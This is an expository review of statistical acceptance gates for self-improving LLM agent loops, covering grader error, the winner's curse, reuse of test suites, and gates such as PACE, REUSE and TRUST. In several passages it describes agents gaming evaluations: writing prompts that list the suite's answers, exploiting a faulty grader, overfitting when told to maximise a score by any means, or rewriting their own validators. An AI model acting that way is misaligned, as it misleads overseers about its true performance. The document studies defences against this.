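If a team knows the grader's error rates, it can calculate the true rate from the observed one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) subtract the share of bad runs the grader passes from the observed rate, then divide by the difference between the shares of good and bad runs it passes. For the first agent this gives (0.8375 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) = 0.85, which is correct. Applying the same error rates to the second agent gives 0.88, which is further from its true rate of 0.80 than the raw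 score was. The correction works only if the error rates hold for the agent under test, so a team has to measure them again on that agent's own runs.

That means paying people to label runs. With 100 test cases, plus 50 good and 50 bad runs labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' formula gives the first agent's corrected score a standard error of 6.1 points, compared with 3.6 under perfect grading. Bad runs are also scarce when an agent is good. If its true pass rate is 85%, it takes about 333 runs to collect 50 bad ones. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected for grader error and found that a measured difference between two conditions shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show which condition was better.

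*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the threshold instead of the score. With the first agent's grader, a flawless agent would average only 95%, and a version with a true pass rate of 90% would average 87.5%, so the threshold should be built around 87.5%. If the team leaves the threshold at 90 out of 100, that version's chance of meeting it is 28%, compared with 58% with an error-free grader.

### Choosing the rule

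A fixed pass-rate threshold is the simplest rule, and it suits a first release, when there is no incumbent to compare with. In later releases, it can let a worse agent replace a better one. If the incumbent's true pass rate is 96%, a candidate with a true pass rate of 92% will usually still meet a threshold of 90 passes out of 100.

The alternative is to require that the candidate be worse than the incumbent by no more than a set margin. Both versions run on the same cases, so only the cases where their results differ add to the standard error. In the earlier example, candidate A had nine fixes and six regressions, which gave a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 3.9. The lower limit at 95% confidence is a loss of about 3.4 points, so A satisfies a margin of 5 points but not one of 3. Candidate B, with eight fixes and no regressions, satisfies any margin.

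A smaller margin requires more test cases. Suppose the two versions are equally good and their results differ on 15% of cases. To accept the candidate 80% of the time, the gate needs about 370 cases with a margin of 5 points, and about 2,300 with a margin of 2. With only 100 cases and the 5-point margin, it would reject an equally good candidate about two times in three. These rejections matter more if the candidate is cheaper or faster.

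Losses within the margin also add up, so a loop that accepts a real loss of 2 points in each of ten rounds ends up 20 points lower without breaking its rule. Comparing every candidate with a fixed older version as well as the incumbent prevents this, and a minimum pass rate limits how far performance can fall.

Neither rule accounts for which cases fail. A team can address this by setting a separate threshold for each risk class, based on how much harm a failure would do. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the threshold should rise with the agent's autonomy, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. They also exclude safety from their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) also keeps its measures separate,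 and recommends setting the threshold for each before any runs. This stops a team from lowering a threshold to fit a result it has already seen.

Splitting a suite into classes leaves fewer cases in each. If ten cases involve refunds and the agent passes all ten, we can be 95% confident only that its true pass rate on refunds is at least 74%. The riskiest class therefore needs the most cases, although it is often the smallest. Adding thresholds also means rejecting more good versions. If a good version has a 90% chance of meeting each of three independent thresholds, it has a 73% chance of meeting all three.

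For critical cases, such as sending one customer's data to another, a team may refuse any version that fails even once. With 30 such cases, this rule refuses a version with a true pass rate of 99% about 26% of the time, and accepts a version with a true pass rate of 95% about 21% of the time. Even if a version passes all 30, its true failure rate could be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If the grader wrongly fails 5% of good runs, a perfect agent passes all 30 cases only 21% of the time, so a person should check each failure before it blocks a release. For an action that must never happen, a permission check in the tool gives stronger protection, because it blocks the action however the agent behaves.

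## Why scores rise faster than performance when a suite is reused

The usual error rates for a test score hold only if the team picked the version before seeing the score. A self-improving loop picks versions by their scores and reuses the same cases in every round. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false acceptances in such loops to three sources: picking the best of several candidates, testing in round after round, and writing new candidates using earlier results on the same cases.

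### Three sources of false acceptance

Suppose a gate accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time. If a round has four useless candidates and their errors are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is 18.5% (1 − 0.95^4). With one useless candidate per round, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 rounds is 92%. Both problems would arise even if the team wrote a new suite for every round.

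The standard fix is a Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. Four candidates in each of 50 rounds make 200 tests. If each test has a false-acceptance rate of 0.025%, the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most 5%.

Correcting for the number of tests fails when the proposer learns from earlier results on the same cases. A 5% error rate applies when the candidate is chosen before the cases are drawn at random, so that a useless candidate passes on one draw in 20. In a loop that reuses its suite, the proposer shapes the candidate to cases the team has already drawn. At the extreme, it could write a prompt that lists the answers to all 100 cases. It could do this for whichever 100 cases the team had drawn, so the chance of false acceptance would be close to 100%.

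Scores can rise faster than performance even if the proposer never sees a case. Suppose a suite has 100 yes/no questions on which nobody can do better than guessing. A program tries 49 arbitrary rules, such as answering yes when the question has an even number of letters, and the only feedback is whether each rule scored above or below half. It reverses the rules that scored below half, so each of the 49 now gets about 54% on this suite. It then submits a final rule that takes the majority answer of the 49. The final rule gets about 71 questions right, although it would get only about half of any new questions right. A rule chosen in advance would score that high less than once in 10,000 tries, so the final rule would pass a significance test even after a Bonferroni correction for all 50 submissions. A loop can overfit in the same way if it keeps edits because they happened to raise the score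 and then builds on them.

According to *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), the guarantees for the individual steps of an analysis no longer hold once those steps depend on earlier results from the same data. In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) applies this to greedy acceptance in LLM agents and says that the agent "p-hacks itself", like a researcher who tries many analyses and reports whichever looks significant. Shawn's test limits the error for each candidate separately, but leaves the effect of reuse over a whole run as an empirical question.

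Telling the proposer only whether the gate accepted a candidate reduces the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Sun and colleagues studied gates that compare a standardised gain with a preset threshold, and proved that the threshold has to rise as rounds and acceptances accumulate. If it stays too low by a constant factor, a proposer that receives only the decisions can force a false acceptance with probability approaching one. The proof uses an artificial scoring model and a proposer designed to fool the gate. A language model trying to write a good prompt may do much less damage.

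### The winner's curse

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate how far picking the best candidate exaggerates its gain. Their model starts with fresh cases in each round, so reuse plays no part in this result. Each candidate's measured gain over the incumbent has three components:

measured gain = true effect + shared error + individual error

True effects vary across candidates with standard deviation s. The shared error arises because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent on the same cases. If the incumbent was unlucky on those cases, all the candidates look better than they are. The individual error, with standard deviation e, comes from each candidate's own luck. In the model, all three are independent and normally distributed.

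The loop picks the candidate with the highest measured gain. The shared error moves all candidates equally, so it doesn't affect which one is picked. The candidates differ in their true effects and individual errors, which together have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). On average, the highest of K measured gains exceeds the round's mean by κ times this standard deviation, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

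Only part of that lead is real. True effects account for a share s²/(s² + e²) of the variance between candidates, and the same share of the winner's lead is real on average. The rest is luck:

expected overstatement = κe²/√(s² + e²)

The shared error adds nothing to this on average, because with fresh cases it is as likely to be negative as positive.

If the candidates are all equally good, s is zero and the overstatement is κe. Suppose that no candidate is actually better than the incumbent, that each one's result differs from the incumbent's on 15% of cases, and that the errors are independent. The standard deviation of a measured gain on n cases is then √(0.15/n), or 3.9 points with 100 cases. Multiplying by κ (1.03) gives an overstatement of about 4 points. With 16 cases, the overstatement is about 10 points.

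| Cases | Error of one measured gain | Overstatement, best of 4 | Overstatement, best of 16 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| 256 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

The overstatement is smaller if some candidates really are better than others. If their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer of four on 100 cases appears to lead the round's average by 6.5 points, of which 4.1 are real. On 16 cases it appears to lead by 11.2 points, of which only 2.4 are real, so using the smaller suite exaggerates the lead more and leads to a worse choice of candidate.

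The overstatement is also smaller when candidates share errors. In Hu and Tang's runs, about half of the error variance was specific to individual candidates. At that level, the overstatement for equally good candidates on 100 cases falls from 4 points to 2.8. Agents whose results vary from run to run have more individual error, which increases the overstatement.

### When most proposals do harm

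These figures describe the best candidate before the gate decides whether to accept it. Greedy acceptance also requires a positive measured gain, which increases the overstatement if most proposals are harmful.

Suppose a candidate is truly 3.9 points worse than the incumbent, and the measured difference again has a standard error of 3.9 points. The error averages zero over many tests, but the gate accepts the candidate only when the error exceeds +3.9 points, which happens 16% of the time. In those cases the error averages +5.9 points, so the logged result is a gain of about 2 points when the agent has become 3.9 points worse. Worse candidates need larger errors to pass, so their measured gains overstate the truth by more when they are accepted.

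Harmful proposals seem common after an agent's first easy improvement. Hu and Tang found that when Qwen models rewrote short instructions, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

If every proposal is harmful, the agent can get steadily worse while its log shows only gains. Suppose each round has four candidates like the one above, scored on 100 fresh cases with independent errors. At least one will show a positive gain in half the rounds, so the agent loses 1.9 points per round on average. With one candidate per round, it would lose 0.6 points, so proposing more candidates speeds up the decline. With four candidates and 400 cases, the loss falls to 0.3 points per round.

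This calculation assumes the proposals stay equally bad. A real loop that had lost 20 points would probably start finding true improvements again. Hu and Tang saw this kind of decline on one task in their exploratory runs, but it did not recur in their pre-registered study.

### Lock-in

When the loop reuses its cases, the incumbent's luck carries over from one round to the next. Suppose the incumbent scores 86% on the suite but has a true pass rate of 80%. If a candidate with a true rate of 83% also scores 83%, the gate rejects it for an apparent loss of 3 points, though it would usually beat the incumbent on new cases. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, where the incumbent's lucky score causes the gate to reject real improvements.

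That bar is lower when a candidate inherits more of the incumbent's luck. An edited prompt usually behaves much like the original, so it may pass many of the same cases by luck. If the candidate in the example inherits 4 of the incumbent's 6 lucky points, it scores 87 and the gate accepts it.

Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs offer suggestive evidence of lock-in. With 16 reused cases, the incumbent's gain was overstated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after the tenth. With 256 cases, the final overstatement was 1.7 points. Changes accepted later in the 16-case runs each added 5.2 points to the overstatement, less than the 9.7 implied by the fresh-case model. This difference would be expected if a lucky incumbent were holding candidates back, but the analysis doesn't isolate the cause. In the one setting where Hu and Tang drew new cases every round, the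 final gain was no higher, so lock-in may have had little effect on the gain there.

Lock-in can be useful, because a bar that is too high also keeps out harmful edits. But it makes a stalled loop hard to interpret, because the selection scores look the same whether the proposer has run out of good ideas or the incumbent got a lucky score.

### What can be proved about self-modification

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask when an agent that changes itself can still learn reliably from a limited number of cases. Their answer depends on the set of all agents it could become under its own rule for accepting changes. They measure the size of this set by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is at least 100, there are 100 cases on which some member of the set gets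 a perfect score whatever the right answers are, so a perfect score on those cases is no evidence of skill.

Their main theorem states that learning is guaranteed if and only if this VC dimension is finite. "Guaranteed" means that, for any distribution of tasks, enough cases will bring the agent as close as desired to the best version in the set, with high probability. Wang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates two groups with a polynomial curve and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever its score improves. The guarantee holds only if the degree is capped. Otherwise, no fixed number of cases is enough for every distribution, even though each increase can look justified.

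A second theorem describes a gate that preserves the guarantee. Before looking at the validation cases, the team fixes a set of allowed versions with limited VC dimension. The gate then accepts a change only if the validation gain exceeds a margin equal to twice the largest sampling error anywhere in the set plus a chosen amount τ. With high probability, every accepted change improves true performance by at least τ. This holds even if every round uses the same cases, because the margin covers the sampling error of any version in the set, however the proposer found it.

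The margin is very large for suites of ordinary size. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100 validation cases, the sampling error is 36 points, ignoring a constant factor, so a change would have to gain more than 72 points, twice the sampling error. With 10,000 cases, it would have to gain more than 7 points.

The theorems assume that all cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the validation cases are independent of the training data, and that each version is the best fit to the training data within its class. They mostly treat one kind of change at a time. The second theorem also assumes that the agent can't weaken the gate, so it doesn't apply to loops that may rewrite their own validators. Wang and colleagues leave open how to measure the capacity of a real agent that changes its prompts, tools and memory together.

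The main theorem applies a classical result about fixed learners to the set of versions an agent can reach. It is a worst-case result, and large neural networks often generalise well even though worst-case theory can't explain why. There are only finitely many prompts under a given length limit, so their VC dimension is always finite. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out improvement in a loop that edits such a prompt, and it doesn't estimate how often a particular gate will be wrong.

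### Why reuse has often done less harm than feared

Machine-learning researchers have tuned their models on the same public benchmarks for years, with less overfitting than worst-case theory allows. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, describe two 2019 studies. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, but most models that had improved on the old sets had also improved on the new ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public leaderboards with final test results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

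One explanation is that competing models make many of the same predictions, so there are fewer distinct candidates than submissions. Bertran and colleagues test another explanation, that successful strategies are short. If a few words are enough to specify the winning recipe, it can't contain much information about individual validation cases.

In one experiment, a Claude Opus agent developed machine-learning models on eight datasets, using validation scores as feedback. A second agent compressed each improved strategy into at most 32 tokens, and a third rebuilt the model from only that text and the training data. In 38 of 41 trials, the rebuilt model came within 5% of the original's validation result or beat it. When the first agent was told only whether each attempt beat its best so far, its models did at least as well on held-out data as they did with full scores, on all eight datasets.

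Restricting the feedback in this way also guarantees a limit on how far scores can be from true performance. With 50 attempts, about 14 million possible sequences of feedback end in a seventh improvement, and a correction can cover all of them. The resulting guarantee holds for every improvement together with 95% confidence. For the seventh improvement, it keeps the score within 4.7 points of true performance with 5,000 validation cases, and within 33 points with 100 cases.

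Bertran and colleagues also deliberately induced overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. In all 38 cases, that advantage disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model from a 128-token description.

These findings are reassuring for an agent loop only if it runs under similar conditions. All eight validation sets had at least 5,000 items, whereas SkillOpt's selection set for household tasks had 140 and Self-Harness used 64 command-line tasks in all. In the successful runs, agents never saw the validation examples. A proposer that reads traces from the cases the gate uses, as in AgentDevel, more closely resembles the runs that overfitted, although it isn't told to raise the score at all costs. A long skill file also has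 room for rules that fit particular cases, unlike a 32-token recipe. Short rules don't protect against a faulty grader, because a rule that exploits the grader will also score well on held-out cases.

Even on a large suite, a loop can accept changes that don't help while overstating its final score only slightly. Sun and colleagues ran a loop that kept the best of up to eight changes to a classifier, using the same 2,000 cases for 200 rounds. Scores on those cases overstated the final gain by only 0.4 points on average, but nearly a fifth of the accepted changes brought no improvement on held-out data.

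## Acceptance rules that limit false acceptances

Greedy acceptance keeps a candidate whenever it raises the total score, even if the rise could easily be due to chance. A statistical gate keeps a candidate only if one with no real advantage would rarely score as well. These gates differ mainly in whether they limit false acceptances for each candidate or over a whole run, and in whether the loop may reuse evaluation cases.

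### The exact sign test

The simplest statistical gate ignores every case on which the two versions agree, because those cases don't help to tell them apart. That leaves the fixes and regressions. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, a case on which they differ is at most as likely to be a fix as a regression. The p-value is therefore the chance that a fair coin, tossed once for each differing case, would give at least as many heads as there were fixes:

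p = P(Bin(M, ½) ≥ fixes), where M = fixes + regressions

This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). Candidate A has nine fixes among 15 differing cases. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in 15 tosses 30% of the time, so p = 0.30. All eight of candidate B's differing cases are fixes, so p = (½)^8 ≈ 0.004. At the usual 5% level, the gate rejects A and accepts B.

A may really be three points better despite the rejection, but 100 cases are too few to tell. With six regressions, A would have needed 15 fixes to pass, while a candidate with no regressions needs only five.

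The test also doesn't limit the number of regressions. A change with 40 fixes and 20 regressions passes easily (p < 0.01). *SAGE* addresses this with a weighted test.

The 5% limit holds only if the cases are independent and the team chooses the candidate before seeing its results on them. If B's eight fixes come from two customer complaints, with four variants of each, only two of the fixes are independent and p rises to 0.25. The team must also choose the number of cases in advance and calculate p once. If it recalculates p after every differing case and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it accepts a useless candidate about 8% of the time within 15 differing cases and 10% within 21, and the rate keeps rising with more cases.

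### PACE: a bet on each differing case

Shawn's PACE lets the gate check after every case whether to accept a candidate. Each candidate starts with a wealth of 1, and the gate runs both versions on one case after another. A fix multiplies the wealth by 1.5, a regression multiplies it by 0.5, and a case on which the versions agree leaves it unchanged. The gate accepts the candidate as soon as its wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the cases run out first.

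B has a wealth of 17.1 after seven fixes and 25.6 after eight, so the gate accepts it on the eighth. A's wealth ends at 1.5^9 × 0.5^6, or about 0.6, and the gate rejects it. The gate would accept A only if its first eight differing cases were all fixes, which occurs in about one ordering in 700.

The threshold of 20 limits false acceptances to 5% because a useless candidate's average wealth never rises above 1, however many cases the gate runs and whenever it stops. When a useless candidate's differing cases are equally likely to be fixes or regressions, its wealth after the next such case averages (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 times its present wealth. The average is lower if regressions are more likely.

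The total wealth of 1,000 useless candidates is at most 1,000 on average. Testing stops when a candidate's wealth reaches 20, so that candidate finishes with at least 20. If more than 50 candidates reached 20 on average, their wealth alone would exceed 1,000, and the others couldn't offset this because wealth is never negative. So on average at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%, can ever reach 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. For a 1% limit, the threshold would be 100.

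PACE requires more evidence than the sign test because it allows stopping at any time. It needs eight fixes without a regression to accept a candidate, while the sign test needs five. On a development set of 40 cases, the default size in Shawn's experiments, a candidate has to score at least 20 points higher than the incumbent to pass PACE.

The size of the bet also affects whether wealth grows. With factors of 1.5 and 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if fixes make up more than 63% of the differing cases, and in A's results they make up 60%. If 60% is also the true share, A is a real improvement, but its wealth will tend to shrink as the gate runs more cases. With factors of 1.2 and 0.8, A's wealth would tend to grow, but it would typically need about 1,000 cases to reach 20.

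### Why the limit covers only one candidate

PACE limits the risk of a false acceptance for each candidate, so the total risk grows with the number of candidates, within a round and across rounds. The team can keep the risk for a round of four candidates at 5% by raising the threshold to 80. B would then fail, because reaching 80 takes 11 fixes without a regression.

A team might instead run four candidates on the suite, pick the highest scorer and put only that candidate through PACE on the same cases. This voids the guarantee, because the winner was chosen for having many fixes on those cases, so the bets are no longer fair. The team can avoid this by picking the winner on development data and then testing it on separate cases.

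Reusing cases from round to round also voids the guarantee. The proof requires that, for a useless candidate, each differing case is no more likely to be a fix than a regression, given everything that happened before. PACE uses the same development set in every round, so a candidate shaped by earlier results on those cases can break this condition. Shawn argues that testing each candidate strictly keeps the problem under control in practice, and reports that a stricter correction across rounds sometimes rejected the only real improvement available.

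### Limiting what the proposer learns

Researchers were working on this problem before LLM agents existed. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission clearly beats the previous best, so competitors cannot build on small gains that came from luck. In the same year, Dwork and colleagues introduced the reusable holdout, which lets analysts query the same held-out data repeatedly but adds noise to the answers so that they reveal little about any single case.

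In 2019, ease.ml/ci brought guarantees of this kind to continuous integration, the automated checks that software teams run on every change. A developer states the condition a new model must meet and the error the team will tolerate, and the system calculates how many test cases are needed.

Limited feedback helps because it leaves fewer ways for a candidate to fit the suite by accident. When the proposer learns about the suite only through the gate's messages, each sequence of messages can lead it to only one set of next candidates. If the gate tests one candidate per round and reports only whether it passed, nine rounds can produce 512 sequences. If the gate reports a score out of 100, each round has 101 possible messages, and nine rounds can produce about 10^18 sequences. If it reports whether each of the 100 cases passed, there are 2^100 possible messages after a single round.

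### REUSE: a share of the error budget for every history

Sun and colleagues base a gate called REUSE on this counting argument. The proposer may use development data freely, but the only information it receives from the suite is which candidate, if any, the gate accepted in each round.

Imagine writing down every possible sequence of decisions before anyone runs the suite. For each sequence, the development data and the proposer's own random choices determine the incumbent and the next candidates. The result is a tree of comparisons, all of them fixed without looking at the suite, so an ordinary sign test is valid for each one. The actual run follows a single path through the tree, but the suite's results determine which path, so REUSE has to guard against errors on all of them. It does this by giving each comparison a small share of the total error budget:

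δ(t, p) = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here α is the limit for the whole run, t is the round, p is the number of earlier acceptances, and K is the number of candidates per round. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. The factors t(t + 1) and (p + 1)(p + 2) make the shares add up to no more than α, even if the run never ends. With α at 5%, the chance that the run ever accepts a change with no true improvement is at most 5%.

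REUSE allocates half of each share to the sign test. In round 1 with one candidate, the share is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so p must be at most 0.00625. B passes with 0.0039, and A fails. With seven fixes instead of eight, B would have failed too. In round 10, after two acceptances and with four candidates per round, 576 histories could have led to this point. The share falls to about 0.000000016, so a candidate needs 27 fixes without a regression to pass.

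| Round | Earlier acceptances | Fixes needed, 1 candidate per round | Fixes needed, 4 candidates per round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 27 |

All these figures assume no regressions. The original incumbent fails only 20 cases on the 100-case suite. In round 10, after two acceptances, REUSE would reject a candidate that passed all 100 cases, even if the incumbent still failed 20.

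The gate uses the other half of each share to set a lower limit on how much the accepted candidate gained, and adds these limits up to certify the total progress of the run. Eight fixes out of eight are enough to show that B is better, but not by how much. The lower limit calculated for B's gain is below zero, so REUSE would accept B but add nothing to the certified total.

### The smallest gain REUSE can detect

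Sun and colleagues also derive the size of the true improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain = √(2dL/n), where L = ln(2/δ)

Here n is the number of cases and d is the share of cases on which the two versions differ. True gains well above this size will almost always pass, and those well below it will almost always fail. The formula is an approximation for large suites, so the figures for 100 cases are rough. If the versions differ on 15% of cases, as A and the incumbent do, it gives:

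| Stage of the run | 100 cases | 2,000 cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Round 1, one candidate | 12.3 points | 2.8 points |
| Round 10, two earlier acceptances, four candidates per round | 23.6 points | 5.3 points |

A candidate that differs from the incumbent on 15% of cases can't gain more than 15 points, so on 100 cases it has almost no chance of passing at the later stage. If A's three-point gain is real, detecting it would take about 1,700 cases in round 1 and about 6,200 at the later stage. A 100-case suite is therefore too small for REUSE to detect much beyond large improvements early in a run.

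A team can reduce the penalty by testing on the suite less often. If it uses development data to pick one candidate per round, K falls to 1. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the loop collected edits using development data and tested the combined draft on the suite only when the draft showed a clear gain on that data. Only tests on the suite count as rounds in the formula. In one set of runs, the loop went through 200 rounds of proposals but used the suite only about four times per run.

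The guarantee requires a suite that did not influence the starting agent or the development data. Many teams would break this condition from the start, because they build suites from past failures already used to improve the prompt. They would also break it later if a developer read the suite's failed traces and suggested an edit.

### Fresh cases for every test

A gate that uses fresh cases for each test doesn't have to restrict feedback on old ones. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003), a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are very hard to obtain for systems like LLM agents, so Wu and colleagues accept statistical evidence instead.

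The loop searches on development data, freezes one candidate, and only then draws the confirmation cases. The error level for attempt k is 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second, 0.42% for the third and 0.25% for the fourth. These levels never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any false acceptance in the run is at most 5%. Each attempt uses up its error level even if the candidate is rejected. With the sign test, B's result would pass in any of the first three attempts but fail in the fourth, and A's would fail in all four.

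Wu and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on an image classifier, using 25,000 random draws from a confirmation pool for each attempt. The first candidate had 3,941 fixes and 954 regressions, and the gate accepted it. The second had gained 0.43 points on the development data but had 401 fixes and 405 regressions on the confirmation draws, and the gate rejected it. The demonstration shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to estimate how often it makes mistakes.

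The gate's ability to recognise real improvements falls quickly over repeated attempts. Wu and colleagues calculated how often their betting test would accept a candidate with a modest true gain, given up to 512 observations. It accepted the candidate 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth attempt. No test at that stricter level could accept it more than 14.6% of the time, so a better test would recover only part of the loss.

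Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite, so the gate eventually stops accepting changes. They credit Feng, Emerson and Simon, who studied updates to medical software in 2021, with describing an earlier form of this problem.

When labelled cases are limited, reusing them can work better than testing each candidate on fresh ones. Suppose a team has 1,000 labelled cases for ten rounds, and the candidate in round 10 truly fixes 8% of cases and breaks none. If the team divides the cases equally, the candidate is tested on 100 fresh cases. It needs 12 fixes to pass but will average eight, so it passes only about 10% of the time. With REUSE, the candidate is tested on all 1,000 cases. It may need 27 fixes, but it will average 80 and almost certainly pass. REUSE's guarantee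 applies only if the proposer receives no information about these cases except the gate's decisions. If the proposer can read traces from them, the team needs fresh cases.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a similar gate into a larger agent. The gate issues an auditable certificate for every change it accepts and counts the risk against a fixed error budget. Wu and colleagues report that part of this system reuses their method of dividing the budget, and that Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe. Proving this is difficult because the agent's own changes can alter the data the gate uses to evaluate the agent.

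Other work, such as Mittal and Gupta's *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit Is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026), relies on sealed audits. Sun and colleagues object that recent statistical gates, including those with sealed audits, typically either treat candidates as independent of the test data or do not account for the information that acceptance decisions reveal.

### Accepting some bad changes

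Limiting the chance of even one false acceptance in a run makes a gate very strict. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) relaxes this requirement in two ways. Its gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that are bad, and counts a change as bad only if it lowers true performance by at least a set margin. In the paper's experiments, the limit is 30% and the margin is 10 points.

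The threshold can therefore fall during a run, whereas in REUSE it rises. If TRUST spreads its budget evenly over 30 rounds, a candidate in the first round needs a wealth of 100 to be accepted. After two acceptances the threshold is 33, because one bad change would now be a smaller share of the accepted changes. An LLM can also assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. It does this before the test, so poor judgement can waste budget but can't break the guarantee.

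TRUST tests whether the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent. With this margin, each case on which the two versions agree counts slightly in the candidate's favour. The result depends on how much of its wealth the gate bets. If it bets a quarter in the first round, A ends at 20 and B at 105, so only B passes. If it bets half, A reaches 113 and also passes, as does a candidate that changes no results. This is consistent with the guarantee, but it means that an accepted change need not be an improvement.

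TRUST also lets the loop reuse cases, on the assumption that reuse makes a bad candidate look better by no more than a fixed amount. In the experiments, this allowance is about 2 points for cases the gate has already used. That is close to the 1.7-point overstatement Hu and Tang measured with 256 reused cases, but far below the 13.6 points they measured with 16. Gao, Qi and Cui give no method for estimating the right value from data, so the guarantee for a small suite depends on an allowance that may be much too low.

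### An interval for the final result

A team may care more about how good the final agent is than about each acceptance. SIREN, from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu and colleagues, 2026), corrects for the winner's curse and gives an interval for the result of the finished search. It doesn't stop the loop from accepting harmful edits, but it helps the team better estimate how much of the reported gain is real. A held-out set that the team uses only once, at the end, serves the same purpose with simpler statistics, but leaves fewer cases for the search.

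## Experiments that compare acceptance rules

Three studies from 2026 compared greedy acceptance with stricter rules. Shawn tested PACE, Sun and colleagues tested REUSE, and Hu and Tang tested several rules without proposing one as a general remedy. The results seem to conflict, because PACE and REUSE accepted far fewer useless changes than greedy acceptance and ended with similar performance, while no rule in Hu and Tang's main study beat greedy acceptance over whole runs.

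### One planted improvement

Shawn tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The loop could change only the system prompt, and a separate model proposed one edit per round. The gate scored every edit on the same 40 selection cases, and Shawn audited each decision on 120 cases that the gate never used. An acceptance counted as false if accuracy on the audit cases did not rise, and as harmful if it fell.

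In the main comparison, Shawn put a harmful instruction into the starting prompt. Deleting it was a large, known improvement among edits that mostly had little effect. The 0.5B model couldn't solve the problems even without that instruction, so the comparison used only the two larger models, with five runs per rule.

| Model | Rule | Acceptances per run | False | Harmful | Gain on audit cases (± standard deviation) |
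|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 points |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 points |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 points |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 points |

PACE accepted the planted improvement in every run and nothing else. With only five acceptances per model, the share of false acceptances could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Both rules ended with the same accuracy on the 1.5B model. On the 3B model, greedy acceptance averaged 20 points lower because harmful edits caused large drops in some runs, but Shawn considers this gap within the noise of five runs. PACE also used about 18% fewer evaluations because it can stop a test early.

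A paired test with a fixed number of cases matched PACE on both models. The experiment therefore supports testing each candidate, but does not support preferring a betting test to a simpler one.

Shawn also varied PACE's error limit from 1% to 10% and the selection set from 20 to 80 cases, using the 1.5B model and three runs per setting. PACE found the planted improvement in every run and made no false acceptances, while 33 to 53% of greedy's acceptances were false. This is a weak test of PACE's settings because the planted improvement was large. A gain of 57 points on 40 cases means about 23 more fixes than regressions, and even at the 1% limit PACE needs only 12 fixes without a regression to accept a change.

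When the harmful instruction was milder, deleting it added about 18 points, or seven net fixes on 40 cases, which is close to the smallest gain PACE can detect with that many cases. PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18, although 17% of the edits greedy acceptance let through were harmful. Most edits to a working agent would add much less than 18 points, so PACE would miss more of them on a suite of this size.

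### Runs with nothing to gain

Shawn then ran each of the three models three times without a planted improvement, at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt could get a different score each time. Greedy acceptance kept between 13 and 21 edits per run, and the audit labelled 72 to 100% of them false. Across the three runs for each model, PACE accepted one edit at 0.5B, one at 1.5B and none at 3B. Both accepted edits seem to have been false, since the reported false rate of 33% fits an average over three runs in which one run had a single, false acceptance. PACE's record of no false acceptances therefore appears to apply only to the runs with a planted improvement.

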